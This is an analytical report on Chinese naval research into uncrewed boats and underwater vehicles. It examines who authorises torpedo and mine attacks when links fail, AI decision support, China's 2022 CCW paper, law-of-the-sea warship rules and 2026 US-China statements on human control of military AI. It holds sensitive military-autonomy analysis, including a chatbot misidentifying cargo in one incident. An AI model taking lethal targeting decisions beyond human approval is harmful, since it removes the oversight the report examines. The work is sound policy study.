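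Xie Wei and Gong Junbin are ship designers at the China Ship Development and Design Center in Wuhan, which designed *Zhu Hai Yun*. They can propose a way of fighting, but the navy decides whether to adopt it. University researchers have more freedom to choose problems for their technical interest, though some write jointly with PLA units. Li Jie's 2018 prediction that a mothership would control the swarm was commentary for a newspaper. Journal articles by any of these people show what specialists propose, but they are much weaker evidence of the orders the navy would give a vehicle.

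### People command and machines execute

*Underwater Attack–Defense Confrontation System and Its Future Development* (Xie, Yang and Gong, 2019) says that submarines and other crewed platforms "mainly undertake the task of combat command" (主要承担作战指挥任务), while unmanned systems search and provide firepower.

In one scenario, a group of UUVs searches an area along planned routes and tracks whatever it finds. The group relays the target information to a crewed platform, which makes a decision and then sends the UUVs an attack order (决策后向 UUV 群下达攻击指令). The platform also assesses the damage and whether a second strike is needed. A person on that platform could therefore approve each attack.

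The second scenario uses weapons that lie hidden in important waters until someone activates them remotely in wartime. When an enemy carrier group comes within range, a command vessel further back sends a strike order with target information. After the weapons fire, the command vessel decides whether to approach for another attack. If the link fails before the order arrives, the weapons should stay dormant, which makes losing contact with them much safer than losing contact with weapons that need an order to stop.

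In their general account of underwater combat, however, Xie and colleagues say the attacker acts on instructions from a higher command post "or a preset attack strategy" (或预设的攻击策略). People would still write that strategy, but an attack could then go ahead without anyone looking at the particular target.

They mainly propose to overcome poor communication by improving the link. They recommend studying an American design that uses a few surface buoys, many seabed buoys and thin optical fibres to carry data over hundreds of kilometres in water more than 3,000 metres deep. Such a network could make human approval practical for underwater vehicles in a prepared area. It would be of little use to a vehicle outside that area, and an enemy who found the buoys or fibres could destroy them.

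Two years later Xie and Gong wrote a broader review with other designers and Air Force Engineering University researchers. *Research advances in the development status and key technology* (Xie, Tao and colleagues, 2021) tabulates foreign trials under two headings, communication and "cooperative command" (协同指挥). The command trials mostly concern control systems that can direct several kinds of vehicle, including one American system that handled eight at once. In a French demonstration, three unmanned systems detected, identified, intercepted and destroyed a small enemy boat. The table does not record who approved the interception.

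"Command" can therefore mean a software system as well as an officer's decision, so a reader cannot infer human control from the word alone. The abstract of *Research advances in the development status and key technology* names six key technologies: self-organising communication, shared situational awareness, task allocation, route planning, formation control and virtual testing. Human approval is not among them. This omission doesn't show that the designers dropped the crewed commander described in the 2019 scenarios, since they may regard approval as a procedure rather than a technology.

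### People set the mission and supervise

Qiu and colleagues give people a wider role than approving attacks. They write that unmanned systems at sea still cannot easily carry out missions entirely on their own, so people have to "command and intervene" (指挥和干预) according to the task and how it develops. They expect human-machine teamwork to remain the main way of using such equipment for some time, and they recommend a command system that combines automatic task planning with remote monitoring and control.

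The writers acknowledge that weak communication makes it difficult to monitor and control underwater vehicles in real time, so their recommendation is easier to follow for boats than for a submerged group.

They also write that development should go from small groups to large ones and from one domain to several, and should mean "first fewer people, then none" (先少人后无人). Like Yan and Guan, they justify keeping people involved by the machines' present limits. They write that unmanned platforms cannot match the intelligence of crewed ones in the short term, and that human command and intervention will make swarms usable with current technology.

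Deng and colleagues take a similar view in a table comparing today's AI with a hypothetical future system based on artificial general intelligence, meaning software able to handle a wide range of tasks. Today's systems follow a fixed procedure, such as a preset patrol route, and "need human intervention in unexpected situations" (突发状况下需人工干预), which the table presents as a shortcoming. The future system would work out alternative plans and reorganise its tasks. That would be an improvement for a patrol that runs into fog, but if an armed patrol meets an unexpected vessel, the navy may want it to ask a person. An engineer who removes the need for help could also remove a safeguard.

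The Naval Research Institute does not have a single position on this. In *Development Overview and Inspiration of Collaborative Application of Heterogeneous Unmanned Clusters*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe swarms as "fully autonomous" (完全自主) and recommend building a decentralised system (去中心化集群体系). Several of them work at the institute, and Meng Xiangyao co-wrote both this paper and Qiu's. The two papers are compatible if Sun's describes what swarms should eventually become and Qiu's describes how to use them now. Sun and colleagues also want to combine information from crewed and uncrewed platforms, so a decentralised swarm could still be connected to people. But a commander who wanted to veto an attack would need a way to reach a group that has no central unit.

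Wang Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024), also at the institute, propose a distributed model for mission planning in *海洋自主无人系统跨域协同任务规划模型与技术发展研究*. Under such a model, a person could still set the mission and its limits but would have more trouble checking the finished plan, because the vehicles might revise parts of it after leaving.

### AI prepares the decision

A third group of writers would keep the commander but change how decisions are made. The best-known version of this idea is "super-brain" decision support, 超脑化辅助决策, a term the Jamestown Foundation takes from a February 2025 article by Ding Zhenguo, Huang Peirong and Jiang Haitao in the journal *Ship Electronic Engineering*. Chinese naval thinkers increasingly see war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, weapons and command posts, and such a system would send a commander far more data than staff could process. Ding, Huang and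 Jiang therefore consider the super-brain inevitable.

The word 辅助 means "assist" or "auxiliary", so the phrase leaves the decision to someone else. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the writers expect command decisions to rely heavily on AI that can calculate and perceive, and eventually on AI that can reason. This reliance can reduce the officer's role without changing the formal rules. Suppose the software sorts 200 contacts and presents the five it rates most dangerous. The officer may choose freely among those five but never consider the other 195, or learn that one of the five is a misidentified ferry.

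Shan, Pei and Liu (2024), in *Research on Cooperative Combat Based on Man-machine Combination Intelligence*, propose "mixed decision-making" (混合决策) for battles at sea. Shan serves in PLA Unit 92941 at Huludao, and the other two work at an electronics engineering institute in Beijing. They expect combining human and machine intelligence to speed up decisions, improve situational awareness and allocate resources better. They do not explain in the abstract what happens when the officer and the software disagree, which a navy would need to settle before calling the human role a safeguard. The language-model "commander" that Yang and colleagues tested goes beyond advice by generating the boats' commands.

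Crewed submarines offer a more cautious precedent. The South China Morning Post's *China's plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*, a 2018 report on software to help the commanders of nuclear submarines, quotes a researcher as saying, "There must be a human hand on every critical post." The researcher's reason was "safety redundancy", so that a person could take over if the machine failed. A submarine can follow this rule at any depth because its crew is aboard, whereas a swarm can follow it only through a communications link.

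### Vehicles that decide for themselves

Ma and colleagues conclude that a UUV must complete its torpedo-attack decisions by itself (依靠平台自主完成), because poor underwater communications mean it cannot rely on exchanges with people. They divide these decisions into how urgently to attack, which torpedo and guidance to use, where to fire from, and how to get there. They treat judging what the target is as an earlier step and a precondition for the attack.

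Their choice of torpedo also affects human control. A submarine's crew can steer a wire-guided torpedo after launch, but Ma and colleagues think current UUVs cannot do this as a crewed vessel does. They prefer torpedoes that find the target by sound, fired in pairs. If each torpedo has an independent chance p of hitting, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)²

so two torpedoes with a 60 per cent chance each give 84 per cent together. But without a wire, nobody can redirect them or call them off. The launch becomes the last moment at which a person, or the vehicle, can change the decision.

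Several of the same academy researchers have tried to automate one part of it. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven Autonomous Decision-making Method for the Effective Position of AUV Torpedo Attacks*, call autonomous decision-making the "most marked difference" (最显著区别) between unmanned underwater vehicles and crewed platforms. They simulated attacks on surface ships from many positions and estimated q, the probability that the torpedo would find its target. In simplified notation, they then labelled each position:

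y = 1 if q ≥ τ, and y = 0 otherwise

where τ is the lowest acceptable probability. Machine-learning programs learned to predict y directly, so the vehicle would not have to run a slow simulation during the attack. Programs that combine many simple decision rules worked best, because the two kinds of position were unevenly represented. If only 50 positions in 1,000 are good, a program that always answers "no" is right 95 per cent of the time and completely useless.

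People can set τ before the mission to decide how unlikely a shot must be to succeed before the vehicle rejects it. This threshold does not govern how certain the vehicle must be that the ship is an enemy, because the program labels an excellent firing position 1 even if the target is the wrong ship.

The three missions in Ma and colleagues' paper also differ in who gives the order:

- **Near an enemy port**, UUVs scout ahead and report what they find. The group then attacks from several directions, on orders from a command centre ashore or from a "command-type UUV" (指挥型 UUV).
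- **In an ambush**, vehicles wait near a channel. After finding a target, they can "attack autonomously on order" (听令自主攻击) or guide the mother submarine or other forces to it.
- **Near the Chinese coast**, vehicles patrol with fixed listening equipment and strike or delay intruders. Ma and colleagues mention no order in this case.

With a command-type UUV, the order to attack may come from a machine. CCTV's account of the L30 exercise also left that possibility open.

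The coastal case is also surprising because Chinese submarines leave port through those waters, so the danger of attacking a friendly vessel is probably greatest there. Fixed listening equipment is also likely to have cables to the shore, which would make it easier to ask a person before attacking. Ma and colleagues may have taken an order for granted, since they are describing missions rather than writing rules of engagement.

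Their argument about speed is open to question too. They want fast decisions because a surprise attack depends on speed. But they write that a UUV, being cheap and hard to detect, usually faces little threat and should attack in the "normal" way, with time to study the target. That may also leave enough time to ask for approval.

Ma and colleagues are cautious about removing people. They describe control over weapon launches as very limited in both the semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and call handing authority to an autonomous weapon "a very serious matter" (非常严肃的事情). They require decisions to be accurate and trustworthy, but write that machine learning does not yet represent knowledge or reason logically well enough for engineering use. They treat poor contact as the normal condition and design the vehicle around it, and they set no rule that authority passes to the vehicle the moment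 contact fails.

### The robotic submarines of 2018

Chen's *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era*, published in the South China Morning Post in July 2018, reports that large uncrewed submarines would go out, complete their assignments and return on their own. They might contact their command periodically for updates, but their designers meant them to be able to finish without human intervention. According to the researchers Chen cites, however, "the final decision" on whether to attack "will still be in the hands of commanders".

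The original article thus confirms the later summaries, but it does not explain when the commander makes the final decision. The planned missions included laying mines and making suicide attacks on enemy vessels. Before a suicide attack, a commander could wait for a report from the submarine and approve the particular target. A commander who decides to lay a mine would not have that chance to consider the victim, because the mine's sensor determines which ship sets it off, perhaps weeks later. Both would fit a loose reading of "final decision".

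The speakers' standing also limits what can be concluded about the navy's views. *Chinese military creates AI submarines to challenge 'strategic advantage'* (2018) identifies Lin Yang, who confirmed the project, as director of marine technology equipment at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not the navy. The article does not attribute its sentence about commanders to a named speaker. The same researchers said the submarines would have limits "especially at the early stages of deployment", so it is unclear whether the human decision was permanent or a starting arrangement.

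Lin also ran the classified 912 Project, which aimed to develop a new generation of military underwater robots by 2021. Defense One's *China's Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI* (2018) discusses why the leader of a secret programme would give an interview, and suggests that the interview contains hints about Beijing's messaging and deterrence. Announcing robotic submarines might deter an opponent, and promising that commanders will control them might reassure everyone else. The statement could serve both purposes and still be sincere. It is good evidence of how people close to the programme described their intentions in 2018, but it cannot show what instructions a vehicle carries now.

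### Autonomy against controllability

*Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict as a "contradiction" (矛盾) between a system's autonomy (自主性) and its controllability (可控性). The survey is by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which later shared the 116-vehicle pool record. It lists two other contradictions, one between smarter systems and the constraints of the sea, and one between the way crewed and uncrewed vessels cooperate and the existing arrangements for joint missions.

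These contradictions reinforce one another. The sea limits communication and onboard power, so designers who want the vehicles to keep working let them make more decisions, which makes the group harder to predict from ashore. The existing arrangements rely on units that can report and take orders, but a group of submerged vehicles may do neither for hours. Wang, Peng and colleagues expect the resulting difficulties to affect the systems' size, variety of vehicles, security and intelligence. They still expect systems to become more intelligent, so they regard the contradiction as something to manage rather than a reason to stop.

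A vehicle can gain autonomy without becoming harder to control. One that avoids a rock by itself is no harder to recall, and the vehicles in the ROS-DESERT trial became easier to reach by moving on their own. Autonomy conflicts most with control when an onboard decision has an effect that people cannot undo, which at sea mostly means firing a weapon, ramming or crossing a border. *Key technologies and intelligence evolution of maritime UV*, a 2018 paper, proposes a graded scale that defines what equipment can do at each level. A useful scale for command would need a separate grade for each kind of decision, because a single score for a vehicle's intelligence doesn't show which decisions can be undone.

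Hu tries to ease the tension by proposing to move the command centre closer to the boats. The idea comes from edge computing, in which computers near the source of the data do work that a distant centre would otherwise do. The effect on human control depends on where the swarm's computer is, which Hu's abstract does not specify. An officer could sit beside a computer on a crewed mothership, but would need a link to one on an unmanned lead boat. If the work were spread over all the boats, there might be no single place where a person could stop a plan before it took effect.

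Computing near the boats helps mainly by reducing the amount of data sent ashore. Twenty boats each sending video at 2 megabits per second would need 40 megabits per second, but a nearby computer could reduce that to short reports and a few selected pictures. A much smaller link could then carry enough for an officer ashore to judge a target. The shorter distance matters less. A signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel through a high-orbit communications satellite, so a question and answer take roughly half a second. A boat at 35 knots moves about 9 metres in that time, which matters for steering but hardly for approving an attack. Using a nearby computer to select what the officer sees would support human approval, but the same computer could also make that approval seem unnecessary.

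### What the writers take from Ukraine

Ukraine's boat attacks in the Black Sea gave Chinese writers a real war in which to study the link. The Jamestown Foundation's 2025 study traces the warning about jammed boats to two articles in the journal *Digital Ocean and Underwater Offense & Defense*. Tan Fuguo and his co-authors, whom the study identifies as navy researchers, published theirs in August 2025. Zhang Jiakui and his co-authors, whom it describes as experts from the state shipbuilder CSSC, published theirs in December 2024. The warning thus comes from people who study or build such boats and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the boats' weaknesses.

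Chinese experts also suggest learning from a Russian system that finds boats by tracing their remote-control signals. A boat that transmits pictures so that a person can supervise it may therefore give away its position even if nobody jams it. But according to the same body of writing, most shipboard jammers are designed against threats that skim the sea at a low angle, and perform poorly against satellite communications from high above. A boat with a satellite antenna may therefore stay under human supervision where a boat on a microwave link would not.

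A boat's price affects what it should do if the link fails anyway. Ukraine sank the Russian patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*, reportedly worth about $65 million, with Magura V5 boats costing less than $300,000 each. A navy could afford to let such a boat stop or abandon its attack whenever it loses contact. But if every boat did this, jamming would be a cheap and complete defence, and an enemy would jam as much as possible. This is the strongest military reason to let boats continue alone, and it applies even if the navy would prefer to keep people involved.

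The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese experts respond to the limits of unmanned boats mostly by combining them with crewed ships, aircraft and underwater vehicles under unified command. *What can China learn from the US sea drone strike* (Wei, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts urged the PLA to strengthen harbour defences after three American Corsair boats struck an Iranian base in July 2026, reportedly destroying a midget submarine. The Corsair's American maker says the boat can continue its mission if its communications fail, but "mission" could cover anything from returning home to completing a strike.

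### Steering, tracking and attack

Most of these writers separate navigation from combat, but fewer separate the decision to track from the decision to attack. Lou and colleagues treat navigation, which covers perception, planning and movement, as a separate system on which specific missions build. Wang and colleagues, writing about crewed and uncrewed ships, separate reconnaissance from attack. Qiu and colleagues report that in the Shenyang Institute's 2018 air-and-sea trial, vehicles with weak communication autonomously tracked a small, fast target and collected evidence about it, but their account includes no attack.

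In *Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles*, Cao, Shi and colleagues (2025) built separate modules for launch control, wire guidance, detection, search and tracking, and attack. The user enters the positions of both sides at the start, so the simulated vehicle never has to work out who the enemy is. The wire could carry orders where sound is too slow, as far as its length allows. But separate modules can still run one after another without a pause, so an approval step between tracking and attack would have to be added deliberately, and the abstract mentions none.

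| Writers | How they divide the work | Who approves force |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (2019) | UUVs search and track, then attack on order | A crewed platform in the scenarios, though a preset strategy is also possible |
| Qiu and colleagues | People command and intervene during the mission | No separate rule for force |
| Ma and colleagues | Software chooses the firing position and approach | A shore centre or command UUV in one mission, an unnamed source in another, nobody mentioned in the third |
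| Guo and colleagues | Software judges firing positions | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Cao and colleagues | Separate modules for tracking and attack | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Wang and colleagues (ships) | Separate analysis of reconnaissance and attack | Not specified in the abstract |
| Lou and colleagues | Navigation is the basis for other missions | People should be able to intervene in combat decisions |

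In *水下协同作战模式及关键技术* (2024), Sun Shengzhi and colleagues at the China Coast Guard Academy distinguish three groupings: a formation of crewed submarines, a crewed submarine with several UUVs, and a swarm of UUVs alone. A person who could approve the use of force is underwater with the group in the first two, but has to be somewhere else in the third.

Autonomy raises fewer difficulties in some fast decisions, such as using decoys against torpedoes. In *Study on Key Performance and Operational Applications of Underwater Acoustic Countermeasure UUV*, Zhang and Dong (2023), of the Institute of War at the PLA Academy of Military Science, call for vehicles that confuse incoming torpedoes with sound, plan tasks autonomously and work as a swarm. A torpedo at 50 knots covers 2 kilometres in 78 seconds, so waiting for an officer could mean losing the ship. A decoy that makes a noise by mistake may reveal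 a position, but it does not sink a vessel, so autonomy in this role is no precedent for autonomy in firing torpedoes.

### Whether deciding on board solves the problem

Making decisions onboard solves part of the link problem. A vehicle that steers, repairs its formation and tracks a contact without help needs far fewer messages, and it can keep working while an enemy jams the rest. The benefit is less certain for attack decisions, because the people ashore still cannot judge an attack that the vehicle can now carry out without them.

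In some cases a UUV could surface to ask for approval. Ma and colleagues already allow a group near an enemy port to come up covertly and use a satellite. Suppose a UUV waiting 100 metres down detects a submarine, rises at half a metre per second, gives an officer five minutes to answer, and dives again at the same speed. This takes 11 minutes and 40 seconds. A submarine moving at 5 knots travels about 1.8 kilometres in that time, and the UUV may still be able to find it. At 20 knots it would travel 7.2 kilometres and might well be gone. Coming up could also expose the UUV or make it lose the sound it was following. Asking for approval is therefore possible in this example, but a navy would have to decide how many missed targets it would accept to keep that step.

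The cost on the other side appears when people change their minds. Suppose ten UUVs have permission to attack, each makes contact every 12 hours, and each meets something it would attack once every two days on average. A ceasefire begins at a random moment. If T is the time between contacts and λ the rate of encounters, the chance that one vehicle attacks before it hears the news is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

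or about 11.5 per cent here. If the vehicles' contacts and encounters are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten attacks is about 71 per cent. With contact every hour, it falls to about 10 per cent.

The navy could instead let each permission to attack expire two hours after the last contact. The chance of an attack after the ceasefire would then fall to about 3 per cent, even with contacts 12 hours apart, but the vehicles could attack only one-sixth of the time. Ma and colleagues rightly want better recognition software, but it would not remove the risk, because a vehicle might correctly identify an enemy submarine and sink it after the ceasefire.

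## Official and legal texts on vessels out of contact

No treaty deals directly with an armed, crewless vessel that its commanders cannot contact. The closest texts are a Chinese proposal to the United Nations on autonomous weapons, the law of the sea's definition of a warship, and a 1907 treaty on naval mines. All three assume some form of human control, but none settles how much a submerged vehicle needs.

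### China's wording of 2022

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) meets on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In August 2022 the group received China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The paper is a proposal and does not bind any state, including China. China submitted it in English only, so its ambiguities do not come from a later translation.

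China divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it would ban, and "acceptable" ones, which each country would regulate in its own way. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal; it operates with an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task"; "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation"; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it teaches itself new abilities beyond what people expect. China suggests banning only weapons that have all five.

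An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control" and "can be suspended by human beings at any time". It must also comply with the law of war.

Nobody can stop the unacceptable weapon at any point from launch to the end of its mission, while a person can stop the acceptable one throughout. A vessel that people can reach only some of the time fits neither description, and a submerged vehicle is usually in that position.

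In the paper, China also sees no humanitarian concern in autonomy outside the "killing chain", so a swarm that only scouts would raise none, even if it rarely contacted its operators. China also wants the experts to distinguish weapons against equipment from weapons against people. A torpedo fired at a crewed ship is a weapon against both, and the paper does not explain how to classify it.

*China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, quotes researchers who think China has set an "extremely high threshold" for regulation. The Chinese delegates they interviewed disagreed and thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, seven European states proposed a ban with fewer conditions the same year. It would outlaw lethal systems that operate completely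 outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A submerged group launched on a named officer's orders might escape that ban too, since the officer provides a chain of command even while the group is out of contact.

### The wording applied to three vessels

In each of the three hypothetical cases below, the vessel is armed and can choose a target by itself. The answers are an analysis of the English wording, not a Chinese ruling on any system.

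| Case | "Always under human control" | "Suspended by human beings at any time" | "No way to terminate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat with a live radio link | Met if a person supervises and can intervene. On a stricter reading, a person must also approve each attack | Met while the link works | Does not apply |
| An underwater group that makes contact twice a day | Met only if orders reviewed every 12 hours count as control | Not met between contacts | Does not apply to the mission, but could apply to a single attack |
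| A submerged group that only a timer or preset boundary can stop | Met only if limits set before launch count as control | Not met | Applies, unless an end set in advance counts as a way to terminate |

**The boat** is the easiest case, but "at any time" is a hard standard to meet even with radio. If the link works for 99 per cent of a ten-hour patrol, it is down for six minutes, during which a boat at 35 knots travels about 6.5 kilometres. Designers can solve this by having the shore station send a short "permission continues" message every few seconds and making the boat lock its weapons when the messages stop. A person can then suspend an attack by stopping the messages, but an enemy can also suspend it by jamming the link.

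A stop order issued at a random moment takes six hours on average, and 12 at most, to reach the group that makes contact twice a day. People can end the mission, so the group does not have China's third characteristic. But they can suspend it only when the group makes contact, not at any time, so the group does not qualify as acceptable either.

Whether it has the second characteristic, autonomy, depends on what "task" means. If the task is a 30-day patrol, people intervene about 60 times, so human control is not absent from "the entire process". If the task is a 20-minute attack on one ship, the chance that a scheduled contact falls within it is about 3 per cent, so nearly every attack would run from start to finish with no human involvement. China's paper does not define "task", so a navy could describe the same vehicles as autonomous or not.

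Whether **the group with only a timer** can be terminated depends on what "terminate" means. The more natural reading is that somebody must be able to end the operation after it has started and before it would have ended anyway. On that reading, nobody can terminate this group. A defender of the system could argue that the officer who set the timer to 72 hours provided a way to end the operation. But every vehicle eventually runs out of energy, so if any foreseeable end counted, China's third characteristic, being impossible to terminate, would apply to almost no vessel.

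China's proposed ban would probably not cover the weapon, even though nobody could stop it. Its software might distinguish warships from other vessels, and its designers might have switched off learning after the tests. It would then lack the fourth and fifth characteristics of what China calls an "unacceptable" weapon.

A timer is also more reliable than a boundary. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by about five seconds after 72 hours, so a timer needs almost no margin for error. A vehicle moving at 3 knots covers about 400 kilometres in that time, and a navigation error of 0.1 per cent of the distance would put it about 400 metres from its estimated position. A boundary close to a shipping lane or a neutral coast therefore needs a margin to allow for that error.

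### Later texts

China has not repeated its termination test in every later statement. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a CCW meeting that November, calls for military AI that is "people centered" and complies with international law, but it does not use the phrase "human control" or include any condition about stopping a weapon. It refers approvingly to China's earlier position papers, so the omission is only weak evidence of a change in policy. The paper covers the whole convention, including landmine clearance, and gives autonomous weapons only part of one paragraph.

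The GGE on LAWS's own draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), treats limits set in advance more favourably. It would have states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously. A timer and a boundary are restrictions of this kind. The draft also requires a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations, including the effects of identifying, selecting and attacking targets. An officer could make that assessment before launch for an area with only warships in it, but much less easily for a strait where ferries and fishing boats might appear the next day.

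The submerged group with a timer might satisfy the experts' draft but not China's description of an acceptable weapon. China's proposed ban is narrower than most alternatives, but its standard for acceptable weapons, taken literally, is stricter than the experts' draft on stopping them.

Delegates were still adjusting the draft's wording in 2026. According to a UN transcript of one session, the Greek delegate preferred an earlier version but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In a working paper that August, the International Committee of the Red Cross supported the draft's definition of autonomous weapons and warned against weakening or narrowing it (ICRC 2026).

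The draft has no legal force. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a CCW conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says that Russian objections blocked a stronger mandate. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so one objection was enough.

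### Whether a crewless vessel can be a warship

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks of its nationality. It must also be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

Read literally, Article 29 means that a vessel with nobody aboard has no crew and cannot be a warship. A more flexible reading is that the article does not require the officer or the crew to be on board. On this reading, an officer ashore can command the boat, and the sailors who operate it remotely are under the same discipline as sailors at sea.

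The flexible reading fits the boat with a live link, whose operators do much of what a crew does. It fits the group that makes contact twice a day poorly and the group with a timer worst, because nobody is operating those vehicles when they attack. The argument that an officer commands them through the orders they carry would also apply to a torpedo, which nobody calls a warship. A navy might prefer to treat small vehicles as equipment of their mothership, but this is awkward for a large uncrewed submarine thousands of miles away.

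Under the literal reading, one of the navy's new boats with an optional cockpit would be a warship if it left harbour with sailors aboard, but would stop being one when they got off before a minefield.

Warship status affects a vessel's immunity and its right to attack. Warships are immune from other states' jurisdiction on the high seas, but Article 96 gives the same immunity to other ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service, so a crewless naval boat could be immune without being a warship. Its right to attack would be less certain, because the traditional law of naval warfare largely reserves attacks on enemy shipping for warships and military aircraft. Police boats such as the L30s off Zhuhai fall under Articles 110 and 111, which let a state authorise clearly marked government ships to board or pursue vessels in certain circumstances. It is unclear whether a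 boat with nobody aboard can carry out a boarding.

In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, off the Philippines. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded it back. China's defence ministry described it as an unidentified device that might endanger shipping, and China returned it within a week. By treating the matter as one of safety, China avoided taking a public position on the glider's legal status. China now has many such vehicles of its own and would have reason to want them protected.

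The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also contains a rule that depends on a vessel being able to receive messages. Under Article 30, a coastal state may require a warship to leave its territorial sea if the ship breaks the state's rules and disregards a request to comply. If a submerged vehicle drifted into the territorial sea and never received the request, it could not be said to have disregarded it. The vehicle would already be breaking Article 20, which requires underwater vehicles in innocent passage to travel on the surface and show their flag.

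### Who answers for its acts

The state's responsibility is fairly clear. Under Article 31 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state is responsible if its warship, or another of its non-commercial government ships, breaks the rules on passage and causes damage to a coastal state. China could not avoid a claim by arguing that its vehicle had no crew. In war, a state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever equipment they use.

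Finding the responsible person is harder. Under China's 2022 paper, people who develop and use autonomous weapons must be trained and are expected to observe the law, but the paper does not allocate blame among them. Suppose a group sinks a ferry 40 hours after its last contact. The officer who launched the group may have checked the area carefully and seen no ferries on the schedule. An engineer may have set the recognition threshold, and a senior commander may have allowed the group to go 72 hours without a check. Each could attribute the mistake to someone else's part of the decision.

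The draft's "responsible chain of command" would help if it required one officer to accept the whole set of limits before launch. It would then be fair to hold that officer responsible for choosing a 72-hour limit when 12 hours would have been enough, though not for every misidentification.

### The mine and torpedo rules of 1907

The oldest text is the most exact about loss of control. Hague Convention VIII deals with naval mines, and its first article, which the US State Department reproduces, contains three rules:

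- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The first rule allows loss of control over a mine but limits how long the mine may stay dangerous afterward. If it applied to the group that makes contact twice a day, the vehicles would have to stay disarmed for 11 of every 12 hours. It does not apply to them directly, because a vehicle that steers itself and fires torpedoes is not a drifting contact mine. The rule comes closer to covering a small explosive vehicle that drifts until a ship touches it.

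The torpedo rule applies regardless of who fires the weapon, so it also covers torpedoes fired by an uncrewed vehicle. If UUVs fired in pairs, as Ma and colleagues prefer, then at the 60 per cent hit rate in the earlier example, at least one torpedo would miss in 64 per cent of attacks and have to become harmless. The rule is harder to apply to a homing torpedo, which may turn round and search again after passing its target. A lawyer would have to decide whether it has missed after the first pass or only when it stops searching. The rule might also cover an uncrewed submarine built for suicide attacks, which is arguably a very large torpedo.

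Article 3 also requires a state that has laid anchored contact mines to announce the danger zones if the mines are no longer under surveillance, as soon as military needs permit. A navy could do the same for an armed swarm it has lost contact with, though this would reveal roughly where the swarm is.

The Dutch government lists China as a party to the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907). China acceded on 10 May 1917, and the treaty entered into force for it on 9 July, with no reservation recorded. The list does not show how the People's Republic, founded in 1949, regards that accession. The United States and Japan are also parties.

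The treaty is weaker than this suggests. Under Article 7 it applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party, and the list of parties does not include the Philippines or Russia. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty's history, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound or magnetism without being touched, and so probably excludes many of the mines a vehicle such as the AJX002 might lay. The article concludes that the treaty has nevertheless influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

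### The statements of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

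The second version is much easier to satisfy, because an officer who sends a submerged group to sea with a three-day timer has been involved in launching the operation. The first version would also require a person to take part when the group chooses a ship to attack. Bessent did not define "major" or mention vessels.

The written Chinese account is shorter and more general. In the Xinhua readout of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The sentence is attributed to Xi alone, and the readout does not list it among the points both sides agreed on. It mentions neither weapons nor vessels. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

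An American incident shows why "involved" needs a definition. Chen (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for Chinese state television, recounts a CNN story about a US patrol that prepared to intercept a merchant ship after an intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. The analyst was involved in the decision but passed the error on. Officers discovered it and prevented the interception only because they reviewed the report just before the operation. Submerged vehicles out of contact would have nobody to make that second check.

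Chen also mentions two earlier understandings. In Lima in November 2024, the leaders of the two countries affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover conventional torpedoes and mines. In September 2026, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. If a stray armed vehicle counts as such an incident, its owner could use the channel to warn the other side even while out of contact with the vehicle. The 1907 treaty requires a similar warning for mines that nobody is watching.
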